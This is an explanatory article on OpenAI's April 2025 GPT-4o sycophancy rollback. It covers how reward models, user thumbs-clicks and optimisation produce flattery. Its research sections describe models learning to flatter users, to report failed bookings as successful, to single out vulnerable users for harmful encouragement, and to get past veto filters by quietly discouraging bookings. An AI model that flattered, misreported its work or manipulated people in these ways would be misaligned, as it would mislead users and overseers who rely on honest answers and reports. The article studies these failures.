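# The April 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy rollback and how fast user-approval rewards need refreshing

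## User approval as a training reward before April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company partly blamed a new training reward that drew on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

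Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user when the facts, or the user's own interests, call for something else. By the end of 2024, several groups had measured it and traced part of it to human ratings, and one had trained models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to study the effect. Other researchers had studied a separate problem, that a learned reward becomes less reliable as the model in training changes, and had proposed renewing the reward at regular intervals. Whether renewal could have prevented the flattery of April 2025 depends on which of these problems OpenAI had. Telling them apart requires knowing how a chat model learns its behaviour.

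### From language model to assistant

A chat model starts as a pretrained language model, a network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word. Such a network continues text plausibly, but the result may be unhelpful, misleading or unsafe, so developers train it further. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual sequence as supervised fine-tuning, then reward modelling, then reinforcement learning. In the best-known version, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI used this sequence to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT.

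Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they spotted harmful text. The contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the team trained the model to produce similar ones. The training set covered about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and the rest written by the contractors.

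Imitation has limits because writing an ideal answer takes time, and qualities like tone or tact have no single right answer to copy. Liu and colleagues point out that judging which of two answers is better is much easier, and reward modelling relies on this. For each prompt in a larger set of about 33,000, Ouyang and colleagues had a contractor rank four to nine responses. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the method yields many comparisons per hour of paid work.

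The comparisons then serve to train a reward model. This is a language model whose final layer the developers have swapped for one that outputs a single number, the score of a given response to a given prompt. Training adjusts the network until the scores predict the contractors' choices according to the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

where r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. If A scores one point higher than B, the formula gives a 73% chance that a contractor would pick A. With a lead of two points the chance is 88%. Only the difference between scores enters, so a score on its own carries no meaning, and nothing in the data fixes a level above which an answer counts as good. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the contractors who had supplied their data 72.4% of the time, which is about as often as two contractors agreed with each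 other. For contractors whose choices had played no part in training, the figure was 69.6%. A reward model of this quality is useful because of scale: forty people cannot read all the responses that reinforcement learning generates, and the reward model can score every one.

In reinforcement learning, the language model is called the policy because it chooses the responses. The policy responds to many prompts, the reward model scores each response, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Most recipes also subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the fine-tuned model it started as. They do this because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and an unconstrained policy tends to end up producing responses for which the approximation is bad.

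A commercial system mixes several such rewards. OpenAI has described weighing whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them, and the relative weights shape the resulting model. Scores can also come from sources other than a reward model, such as users' clicks, paid raters, an AI judge or an automatic check (e.g. running the code that the policy has produced).

### How clicks differ from paid comparisons

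Contractors rank several responses to the same prompt, so the difficulty of the prompt and the contractor's mood largely cancel out. A thumbs-up rates only one response, and it may owe as much to an easy question as to a good answer. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that developers cannot apply the standard training method directly to such data. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples and needs no pairs.

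Users also judge under different conditions from hired contractors. InstructGPT's contractors were mostly judging answers to other people's prompts, so they had to guess from the text what the customer wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues warned that they could guess wrong. Users know what they wanted. But the contractors had detailed written instructions and a chat room for questions, and the team asked them to consider truthfulness and potential harm even when the customer had mentioned neither. Users rate answers without instructions, and someone who asks for an opinion on their own poem, or on their side of a family quarrel, has a stake in the answer. They also usually click before they have found out whether the advice was any good, and they may be unable to see what the assistant did. If a chatbot fails to book a flight but reports success, a customer who clicks thumbs-up has no way of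 knowing that the booking failed.

User approval also differs from paid annotation in how much information the model has about its judge, which matters more as models get better at reading people. A policy ordinarily has no information about the contractor who will judge its response, so flattery earns reward in training only if it works on contractors in general. But a user's messages contain many clues about their beliefs, hopes and weak spots. Williams and colleagues conclude that user approval is easier to game than paid annotation, because training can reward a different approach for each sort of person.

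Despite these drawbacks, feedback clicks have real advantages. They cost the provider nothing, arrive continuously, and come from the tasks people actually bring. They also fit the provider's commercial interest in satisfied users. And they are informative because, as OpenAI observed, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

### Stale rewards and wrong rewards

A reward can become stale during training, meaning that it works well at first but stops working because the policy has changed. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains how this happens. The reward model has seen only responses from the fine-tuned model, before reinforcement learning begins. As training goes on, the policy's responses look less and less like those, and the reward model has to score responses unlike any it has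 seen. The scores keep rising while the quality that a human judge would see levels off or falls.

Ackermann and colleagues showed that even unlimited comparisons between the starting model's responses would generally leave the reward model inaccurate on later responses. A reward model can never match human judgement perfectly everywhere, so training finds the version that best fits the responses in the data, which is usually not the best fit for the new ones. The direct fix is to refresh the reward model by collecting judgements on the current policy's responses and training it again. Because this is slow and expensive, Ackermann and colleagues proposed a cheaper substitute that reweights the old comparisons, giving more weight to those whose responses the current policy would be likely to produce. In their tests on summarisation and chat, this method beat the standard recipe without any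 new labels.

A reward can also fail while measuring its target accurately. Suppose a user describes a weak business plan, the chatbot praises it, and the user clicks thumbs-up. A reward model that predicts this click is accurate. If most users behave like this, training on their approval will produce a policy that praises weak business plans, and users will approve of the new policy's responses too. Refreshing the reward with their new clicks won't fix the problem, because it only gives the developer a more accurate measurement of the same undesirable target.

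One can write the total error of a reward as a sum:

(what the developer wants − what the judges reward) + (what the judges reward − what the reward model predicts)

A refresh shrinks only the term on the right. To reduce the term on the left, the developer has to change the judges, the question they are asked, or the weight their answers carry in training.

Whether a reward is stale or wrong, it rises while the answers get worse, and the damage grows with more training because reinforcement learning seeks out responses that score higher than they should. Telling the two problems apart requires having the same judges rate the current policy's responses. If the judges dislike responses that the reward model scores highly, the reward is stale. If the judges like them too but the developer still thinks they are bad, the reward is wrong. A real case can involve both problems.

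### Measuring how rewards go stale

The standard measurements for a reward model that isn't refreshed come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which tested how far one can train against a reward model before true quality starts to fall. Measuring true quality is expensive because it takes a very large number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and called its scores the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then trained policies against the smaller models while tracking the gold reward.

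To express how far a policy had moved they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the policy behaves exactly as it did at the start. Writing d for the square root of this divergence, they found that the gold reward under reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

with R counted from the starting policy's level. The constants α and β depend on the set-up, e.g. on the size of the reward model. The α part describes steady improvement, and the β part describes a loss that sets in as the policy moves away. Gao and colleagues attributed β mostly to the reward model failing on responses unlike its training data, which is staleness in the sense above. Their example is length. If longer answers happen to be better throughout the training data, the reward model will favour length as such,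 and the policy's answers will go on growing after the extra words have stopped helping.

Under this formula, true quality peaks at the distance d = e^(α/β − 1). Whatever the values of α and β, stopping at half the peak distance gives about 85% of the maximum gain, while continuing to twice the peak distance leaves about 61%. At e (about 2.72) times the peak distance, the whole gain is gone and the policy is no better than when reinforcement learning began. The score from the small reward model keeps rising throughout, roughly in proportion to d, so a developer who watches only that score would not notice the decline.

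Gao and colleagues also worked out what refreshing ought to do. Suppose a developer splits the journey into k equal stages and trains a fresh reward model for each. If α and β stay the same from stage to stage and the distances simply add up, the final gold reward is

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

so the refreshes add β·d·log k. Take a policy at the distance where a single reward model would have given its peak gain. With two reward models in succession the gain at that distance is 1.69 times as large, with four it is 2.39 times, and with eight 3.08 times. Each doubling of the number of refreshes thus adds the same amount, and costs twice as much as the last. It is also worth noting what k counts. It is the number of refreshes per distance travelled, and calendar time does not appear in the formula at all. A policy that hardly changes over a month has less need of a new reward model than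 one that changes a great deal in a week.

This was a calculation, not an experiment. Gao and colleagues listed repeated rounds of training among the things still to test, and they expected the formula to break down for very small steps. Two other limits matter more here. Refreshing does not reduce losses in the α term, such as those from noise in the reward. The gold reward model is also right by definition in their set-up, so the labels cannot be wrong. Gao and colleagues acknowledged this and named the mismatch between labels and real human intent as a separate problem that their work did not capture. The formula therefore describes how a reward goes stale and how refreshing helps, but it does not cover flattery that the judges themselves reward.

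Later work has mostly extended these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, so dropping the separate reward model does not remove the problem. Gao and colleagues had found that more data helps, but had not found a clean rule for how much. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) showed that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the ceiling by about 40%. All of the comparisons came from one fixed starting policy, so the result shows how little a developer gains by collecting more of the same data, but not how much the same number of comparisons on newer responses would help.

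### Anthropic's weekly refresh

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was already refreshing its reward models in practice. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers talk with their models and choose between two responses at each turn. They trained reward models, which they called preference models, on these choices, and had noticed that these became unreliable at high scores.

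Bai and colleagues split their comparison data in half and trained one preference model on each half. They then trained policies against one model and used the other only as a check. For up to about 150,000 training samples, the two models gave the policy similar scores. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other, because the policy was earning reward for that model's peculiarities. Bai and colleagues attributed this to a shortage of data. The early models had produced few really good responses, so the comparison data included few pairs of them.

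To fix this, they trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained new preference models and policies on the combined data. They repeated this roughly once a week. Because reinforcement learning tends to narrow the range of a policy's responses, they deployed several versions at once so that crowdworkers would still see some variety.

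Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models, but these also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They trained two policies that differed only in the data behind their preference models, each of which used about 44,000 comparisons. One preference model used only the original collection. The other took about a third of its comparisons from the original collection, a third from responses that an early preference model had picked as the best of several, and a third from the refreshed policies. Crowdworkers again preferred the policy with the newer data. This is good evidence that comparisons of recent responses are more useful than comparisons of old ones, but the experiment did not compare refresh intervals, so it is not evidence that a week is the right one.

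The refreshed data were also harder to learn from. The final preference model agreed with the crowdworkers on 74% of held-out pairs from the original models, but on only 67% of pairs from the refreshed policies. When all the answers are decent, people's reasons for choosing one over another get subtler.

Bai and colleagues describe one failure that refreshing the reward would probably not have fixed. Many of their early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, e.g. recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure at all. To collect data on harm, they had asked crowdworkers to provoke the model and then choose the more harmful of two responses. Such data show what to avoid but contain very little about what a thoughtful answer to a delicate question looks like. They thought more data of this kind would not help, because a flat refusal is already about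 the least harmful answer possible and training could not improve on it. They proposed having crowdworkers choose the best response instead. In the meantime they trained on a larger share of ordinary helpfulness prompts, which partly solved the problem.

### Flattery in the preference data

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used the helpfulness half of Anthropic's data to study sycophancy. The researchers first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and found sycophancy in all of them. The assistants gave warmer feedback on an argument when the user said they liked it, and repeated the user's mistakes, such as naming the wrong author for a famous poem. When a user replied only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised for correct answers, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake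 on 98% of questions. If the user hinted at a wrong answer beforehand, accuracy fell by up to 27% (for Meta's Llama 2).

All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues looked for the cause in feedback data. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from the data that Bai and colleagues had released and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as whether one response was more truthful, more assertive, or closer to the user's stated views. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature raised the chance that the crowdworker had chosen a response. It predicted held-out choices with 71.3% accuracy, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter preference model on the same data, so the 23 features seem to capture most of what a preference model can pick up. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features. But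 no single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also counted in a response's favour.

A small bias in the data can still matter if training optimizes for it strongly. Sharma and colleagues also examined the preference model used to train Claude 2. They assembled 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which the user states one and asks for a comment. The preference model scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. The comparison favored the sycophantic replies, which were the best of 4,096 attempts as judged by another preference model. The corrections were also short, so part of the margin may reflect a preference for fuller answers. When the truthful reply also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still won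 45% of the time.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether people would choose better than the preference model. If humans did prefer the truth, collecting more of their judgements could improve the model. Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair of replies. They tended to choose the truthful reply on easy misconceptions but became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. More feedback from the same kind of people would therefore help with easy falsehoods but may do little for difficult ones. The crowdworkers were also judging someone else's mistaken belief, and a person who holds the belief seems very unlikely to do better.

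Optimising against the Claude 2 preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Some forms increased during reinforcement learning, but two forms decreased when Sharma and colleagues instead sampled up to 32 responses to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began, which suggests that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning also contributed. Still, a preference model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have trained it away, and this one did not. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a re-analysis of three preference collections, somewhat weakens the link between sycophancy and preference data. It found that preferred responses were only slightly more validating on average, and often validated users who were in fact right.

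### Training on simulated thumbs clicks

Sharma and colleagues had studied paid raters. Five months before OpenAI's update, Williams and colleagues studied what would happen if a model were trained on approval from the users themselves. An experiment on real people would have been costly and ethically doubtful, so they simulated the users with language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. In each round, they gathered conversations between the simulated users and the latest version of the model, marked the especially good and bad ones with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from the user's point of view, and trained the model on these marks with KTO.

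In this design, the feedback was new in every round and always concerned the policy's current behaviour, and there was no separate reward model that could become outdated. Staleness can therefore explain very little of what followed.

Williams and colleagues built four settings, with 128,000 different conversation openings between them.

| Setting | What the simulated user rewards | What the policy learned |
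|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, e.g. to use drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking help | Hearing that the booking worked | To report success after an error, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | A good short-term experience after taking the risk | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

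The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and got more extreme as training continued, although safety training had steered the original model away from nearly all of it. It also appeared in other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

Williams and colleagues had instructed their simulated users to reward harm, but plenty of real people want honest advice, especially about drugs. To address this in the therapy setting, they changed the mix so that most users rewarded sound advice and only a minority rewarded encouragement. Even when that minority was as small as 2%, the policy learned to identify these users by cues in the conversation. It encouraged them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of fading as the share shrank. The simulation cannot establish how many real people would give feedback like the 2%, but it gives reason for concern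 even if they are few.

The safeguards tested were only partly effective. Mixing ordinary safety data into each training round helped little, even when it made up 75% of the examples. Another safeguard used a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to veto harmful conversations before training. It was tested in four variants, which included a written list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. Vetoes often reduced the damage, but no variant was clearly best. In the therapy and political settings, the policy could still learn harmful habits from borderline conversations that passed the filter. In the booking setting, the vetoes stopped the policy from lying about reservations, but it then learned to nudge users away from booking at all, for example by questioning whether it was the right time of year to travel, which is harder to notice.

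Williams and colleagues ran their harmful policies through public tests for toxicity and Sharma and colleagues' public tests for sycophancy. Many of the policies scored about the same as the model before training, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, there was no difference from that model. Adding safety data to the training improved the scores, but the policy in the therapy setting kept giving the same harmful encouragement.

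## How the April 2025 update was trained

GPT-4o's training used clicks from real users as one of several sources of reward, alongside a number of unrelated changes, whereas simulated users were the only source of reward in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. OpenAI has named the main components of the update but has not published any quantities. Explanations of the flattery therefore rely on a short official account, later statements by employees, and general theory about how rewards combine.

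### What went into the update

OpenAI regularly revises the models in ChatGPT without renaming them. In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, it released five major revisions, which focused on personality and helpfulness. OpenAI explained on 2 May 2025 that each revision involves a new round of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Engineers try many small adjustments to the training process, test each independently, then combine them in a single model and evaluate it for launch.

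Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times report. They report that engineers built many candidate versions for April, each with a slightly different recipe, to improve science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. The company kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. It then gave these to randomly chosen users in an A/B test and compared their behaviour with that of other users. The users' favourite, which staff called HH, became the April update. User approval shaped the update twice, as a reward during training and again in the choice among finished candidates. Choosing the version that users like best optimises for approval even if the training rewards include no user feedback.

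OpenAI named three changes in HH and indicated that there were others. One was the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Another concerned memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT carry facts about a user from one conversation to the next. In its release notes for 25 April, OpenAI wrote that it had adjusted when the model saves memories and that the model was now more proactive and better at science and mathematics, but it did not mention the reward based on clicks.

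The remaining change was "fresher data", which OpenAI did not explain. In its January 2025 release notes, it had used similar words when it moved GPT-4o's training data cutoff from November 2023 to June 2024. If it meant the same thing in April, the fresher data gave the model more recent facts but did not update the human judgements behind its rewards.

OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial individually but that the changes "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined". It believed that together they had weakened the influence of its "primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses and had "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. It did not disclose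 what the primary reward signal consisted of, how much weight that signal carried, or how sycophantic the model became with each change alone.

### One culprit or several

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that several teams examined what had gone into HH after the release and concluded that its training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) similarly quotes Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, as saying that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, described a complicated mix of reward models on the OpenAI Podcast's *Inside ChatGPT, AI assistants, and building at OpenAI* (2025), and said that training a model to earn more thumbs-up can make it sycophantic "if balanced incorrectly".

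These explanations are closer to OpenAI's than they look, because giving clicks too much weight and giving the primary signal too little influence can be the same imbalance. They differ from OpenAI's on whether the other changes contributed. If the clicks were the only cause, OpenAI could have fixed the problem by lowering one weight. If several changes added up, lowering that weight would have fixed only part of the problem, and a later batch of changes could cause the imbalance again without any clicks.

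Two pieces of evidence suggest that the flattery had more than one cause. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects on behaviour. A system message is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, so its effects are separate from those of the rewards. OpenAI did not list it among the causes on 2 May. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also blamed "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, the version from late March. If GG was already too flattering, the primary reward signal had been limiting sycophancy less well than OpenAI's account implies.

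### Whether the thumbs signal was new

It is unclear whether April 2025 was the first time OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation, published on 29 April, presented this feedback as an ordinary part of how OpenAI teaches its models to apply its principles. It blamed the flattery on too much focus on short-term feedback. Three days later, OpenAI wrote that the update had "introduced an additional reward signal" from the same clicks. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the InstructGPT paper, took this to mean that OpenAI had added such a reward for the first time. He considered any use of thumbs-up data risky.

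OpenAI had trained on its users' preferences in some form before April. When it updated GPT-4o in August 2024, it wrote that the team was experimenting with research methods based on user feedback, among other things. People involved in the training told the Wall Street Journal, in a report reprinted by To Vima as *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, that researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices. InstructGPT's contractors made similar comparisons, but these users were choosing between answers to their own questions.

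OpenAI's two statements are compatible if clicks had previously played some other role, such as helping to select examples for fine-tuning, and became a separate reward only in April. "Additional" could also mean that OpenAI added a second click-based signal to an older one. If OpenAI built the reward for this update, presumably from recent clicks, it had little time to go stale before release, whereas a reward carried over from earlier updates might have been stale as well as wrong.

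### How a new signal dilutes an old one

Suppose that training adds up the reward signals after multiplying each by a weight. OpenAI has not published its method, but this is the simplest arrangement that fits its mention of relative weighting. Take a prompt with two possible replies, one flattering and one honest. For each signal i, let g_i be the flattering reply's score minus the honest reply's score. The flattering reply's lead in total reward is then

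lead = w_1·g_1 + w_2·g_2 + …

where w_i is the weight of signal i. The primary signal contributes a negative term because it scores flattery lower, and a click signal probably contributes a positive one.

Whether a flattering reply scores higher overall depends on how strongly each signal favours or penalises flattery, as well as on the signal's weight. If clicks favour flattery four times as strongly as the primary signal penalises it, and other signals are neutral, any click weight above a quarter of the primary weight puts flattery ahead. A signal with a small weight can decide the outcome when the other signals score the replies almost equally. This probably happens with tone, since an automatic check on computer code, for instance, gives the same score whether or not the reply also flatters the user.

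A new reward signal can dilute the existing ones in two ways. If the weights must add up to one, adding a signal reduces the weights on the others, so the penalty on flattery shrinks. If the developer adds the signal without changing the other weights, the penalty stays the same size but has more reward to outweigh. OpenAI's statement that the changes weakened the primary signal's influence is consistent with either.

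### A worked example of tipping

The numbers in this example are invented. Before reinforcement learning, a model gives a flattering reply to a certain prompt 10% of the time and an honest one 90% of the time, so the odds of flattery are 1 to 9. The total reward scores the flattering reply 0.06 below the honest one. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, ideal training multiplies the odds by

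exp(lead / 0.05)

The 0.05 is the strength of that penalty, and a smaller value would let the policy move further. With a lead of −0.06, the multiplier is 0.30, so the rewards reduce flattery from 10% to about 3%.

Engineers now have three improvements to make, each of which happens to raise the flattering reply's lead by 0.04. One might be a click signal, and another a memory feature that gives the model more of the user's opinions to agree with.

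| Improvements included | Flattering reply's lead | Odds multiplied by | Flattering replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.06 | 0.30 | 3% |
| One | −0.02 | 0.67 | 7% |
| Two | +0.02 | 1.49 | 14% |
| Three | +0.06 | 3.32 | 27% |

Each improvement tested alone gives 7% flattery. That is higher than the 3% without any of them but below the 10% at which the model started, so training appears to reduce flattery in every test. Each improvement alone adds a little under 4 percentage points, so adding up the separate effects would predict about 14%, but all three together give 27%.

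The improvements' effects on the reward add together. But training multiplies the odds of flattery by the same factor for each equal step in reward, so each step adds more percentage points than the last while flattery is the less common reply. Stronger optimisation, with 0.025 in place of 0.05, makes this rise more abrupt. Flattery is at 1% with no improvements, 5% with one and 55% with all three. Each improvement then looks safer when tested alone, but the combination is far worse.

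The example shows that OpenAI's explanation is possible, but a single change that raised the lead by 0.12 would also have produced 27%. OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial individually, but this is only weak evidence against a single cause because the company had no release test for sycophancy at the time.

### When optimisation amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the same exponential rule and work out when training against a reward makes a model more sycophantic. (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Their definition covers only prompts in which the user states or implies something false. For a prompt x and a response y, A(x, y) measures from 0 to 1 how strongly the response endorses the user's stance. The sycophancy of a policy π is

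S(π) = the average of A(x, y) over false-stance prompts x and the responses y that π gives to them

Under the definition, a model that makes a mistake when the user has expressed no view is not sycophantic. Praise for a mediocre poem counts as sycophancy only if one treats the poet's hopes as a false belief, so the definition leaves out part of what went wrong in April. But the main theorem is more general. It holds for any bounded measure of a response, so it could cover unearned praise instead of agreement.

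For responses that either agree or correct, the theorem gives the change in the share of agreeing responses as

change = p(1 − p)(m_1 − m_0) / Z

Here p is the share of agreeing responses before training. A response with reward r has weight exp(βr), where β is the strength of optimisation (1/0.05 = 20 in the example above). The average weight is m_1 for agreeing responses, m_0 for correcting ones and Z for all responses. With all three improvements in the example, and the honest reply's score set to zero, p is 0.1, m_1 is 3.32, m_0 is 1 and Z is 1.23. The formula then gives a 17-point rise in the share of agreeing responses, from 10% to 27%.

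Training increases sycophancy exactly when m_1 is larger than m_0. The size of the change depends on the factor p(1 − p), which is largest when the starting model is about equally likely to agree with the user's mistake or correct it, and almost zero when the model hardly ever agrees with the mistake.

Under weak optimisation, the condition is that agreeing responses have the higher average reward. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so the formula for the lead also holds for a mixture of signals, with each g_i now an average over many responses. Under strong optimisation, rare but very high scores matter more because the exponential magnifies them, and the direction of the change can reverse. Suppose that every honest reply scores 1, while one in twenty flattering replies scores 5 and the rest score 0. Training on this reward with β = 0.5 makes flattery rarer,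 but training with β = 1 makes it more common. A test run with weak optimisation therefore cannot establish that a reward is safe under stronger optimisation.

### How judges' preferences tilt the reward

Optimisation can amplify a preference for agreement but cannot create one, so Shapira and colleagues looked for its origin in the comparisons used to train the reward model. Only pairs with one agreeing and one correcting reply can shift the reward between the two kinds. For each such pair, they take the log-odds that a judge picks the agreeing reply (the logarithm of the chance of picking it divided by the chance of not picking it), then average over pairs. If the judges' choices fit the formula that reward models use, the reward favours agreement on average exactly when the result is positive.

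A reward model can score corrections higher on average even when judges usually prefer agreement. Suppose the agreeing reply wins 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs and 1% of the time in the tenth. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds of winning are slightly negative, so the reward model gives corrections the higher average score. Judges who reliably reject the worst flattery can therefore keep a reward from favouring agreement, even if they slightly prefer agreement in other cases.

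Judges' choices seldom fit the formula perfectly, so Shapira and colleagues also calculated how strong the bias must be to guarantee a reward tilted toward agreement when they don't. If all the chances lie between 10% and 90% and the reward model is off by 2 percentage points on average, a steady 56% preference for the agreeing reply is enough.

This analysis assumes the reward model has unlimited data and matches the judges as closely as its formula allows, so staleness has no effect. Training still increases agreement when the judges favor it.

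Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why judges might lean that way. Judges may prefer the kinder or more supportive reply even if they do not share the user's belief, or they may share the belief and pick the reply that confirms it. If the second reason is important, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as is always the case with thumbs clicks. The conjecture therefore bears directly on the April update, but Shapira and colleagues did not test it. The experiment by Williams and colleagues does not settle it either, because they told their simulated users what to reward. A direct test would compare ratings of the same replies from the users who asked and from independent raters.

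### Tests on public reward models

To measure how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' public tests, in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the assistant's reply. For each prompt they generated 128 replies, instructing the model to support the user in half and correct the user in the rest. They scored the replies with three public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an answer.

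On most prompts, then, the reward models favoured correction. The same reward can push a policy towards honesty on most questions and towards agreement on a large minority, which an average over all prompts would hide. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the two instructions may have changed the tone and length of the replies as well as their agreement, and that the experiment did not control for either. Commercial developers also often use much larger reward models than those tested.

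Next they tested whether the tilt predicts the effect of optimisation. They split the prompts by which kind of reply the reward model favoured, sampled replies from a different model that had been through supervised fine-tuning only, and kept the highest-scoring reply to each prompt. As they sampled more replies per prompt, agreement with the user's mistake rose where the reward favoured agreement and fell where it favoured correction. This shows that the tilt, which they had measured on replies another model was instructed to write, carries over to replies given without such instructions. Part of the effect is automatic, because picking the highest score favours whichever kind of reply scores higher. A version of the second model that had also been through reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the version with fine-tuning only.

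### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward during training by subtracting a penalty λ from the score of every agreeing response to a false-stance prompt. The smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from rising above its starting level is

λ = max(0, (1/β) log(m_1/m_0))

The resulting policy is provably the closest one, in KL divergence, to the policy that training would otherwise produce. The penalty changes the balance between agreeing and correcting, but not the relative probabilities of different replies within each kind. A second version uses a single penalty for all false-stance prompts, because calculating λ for every prompt would take too much computation.

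In the worked example with all three improvements, λ is 0.06, which exactly cancels the flattering reply's lead. Flattery returns to 10%, the level before reinforcement learning, rather than the 3% that the original rewards had achieved. With only one improvement, the formula gives no penalty because flattery, at 7%, is already below the starting level. A developer in OpenAI's position, whose earlier rewards had been reducing sycophancy, would need a stricter target than the starting model.

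Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty in a full training run. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement score when choosing the best of several responses, but they do not establish how much of the benefit of ordinary training would remain. The method also requires a developer to recognise false beliefs, which is feasible for trivia but much harder for a business plan or a family quarrel.

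It also needs a reliable detector of agreement, such as an AI judge or a small classifier. Users often imply their views, and a reply can endorse them through selective framing without explicitly agreeing. Shapira and colleagues warn that a policy in training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The detector could then go stale as a reward model does, and the developer would have to refresh it as the policy changes.

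## Why the checks before release passed the update

Testing each change separately could miss a problem that appeared only when the changes were combined, so much depended on the tests of the finished model. OpenAI describes four kinds: offline evaluations on fixed prompts, hands-on sessions with expert testers, safety evaluations and a small A/B test. The expert testers sensed that something was off, but the other checks gave no reason to stop the update, and OpenAI released it.

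### Offline evaluations

OpenAI tests candidate models on datasets covering mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and uses the scores as a proxy for how useful people will find the model. HH's results "generally looked good", including on the tests of behaviour. OpenAI later concluded that these tests were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy. It has not published the datasets or HH's scores.

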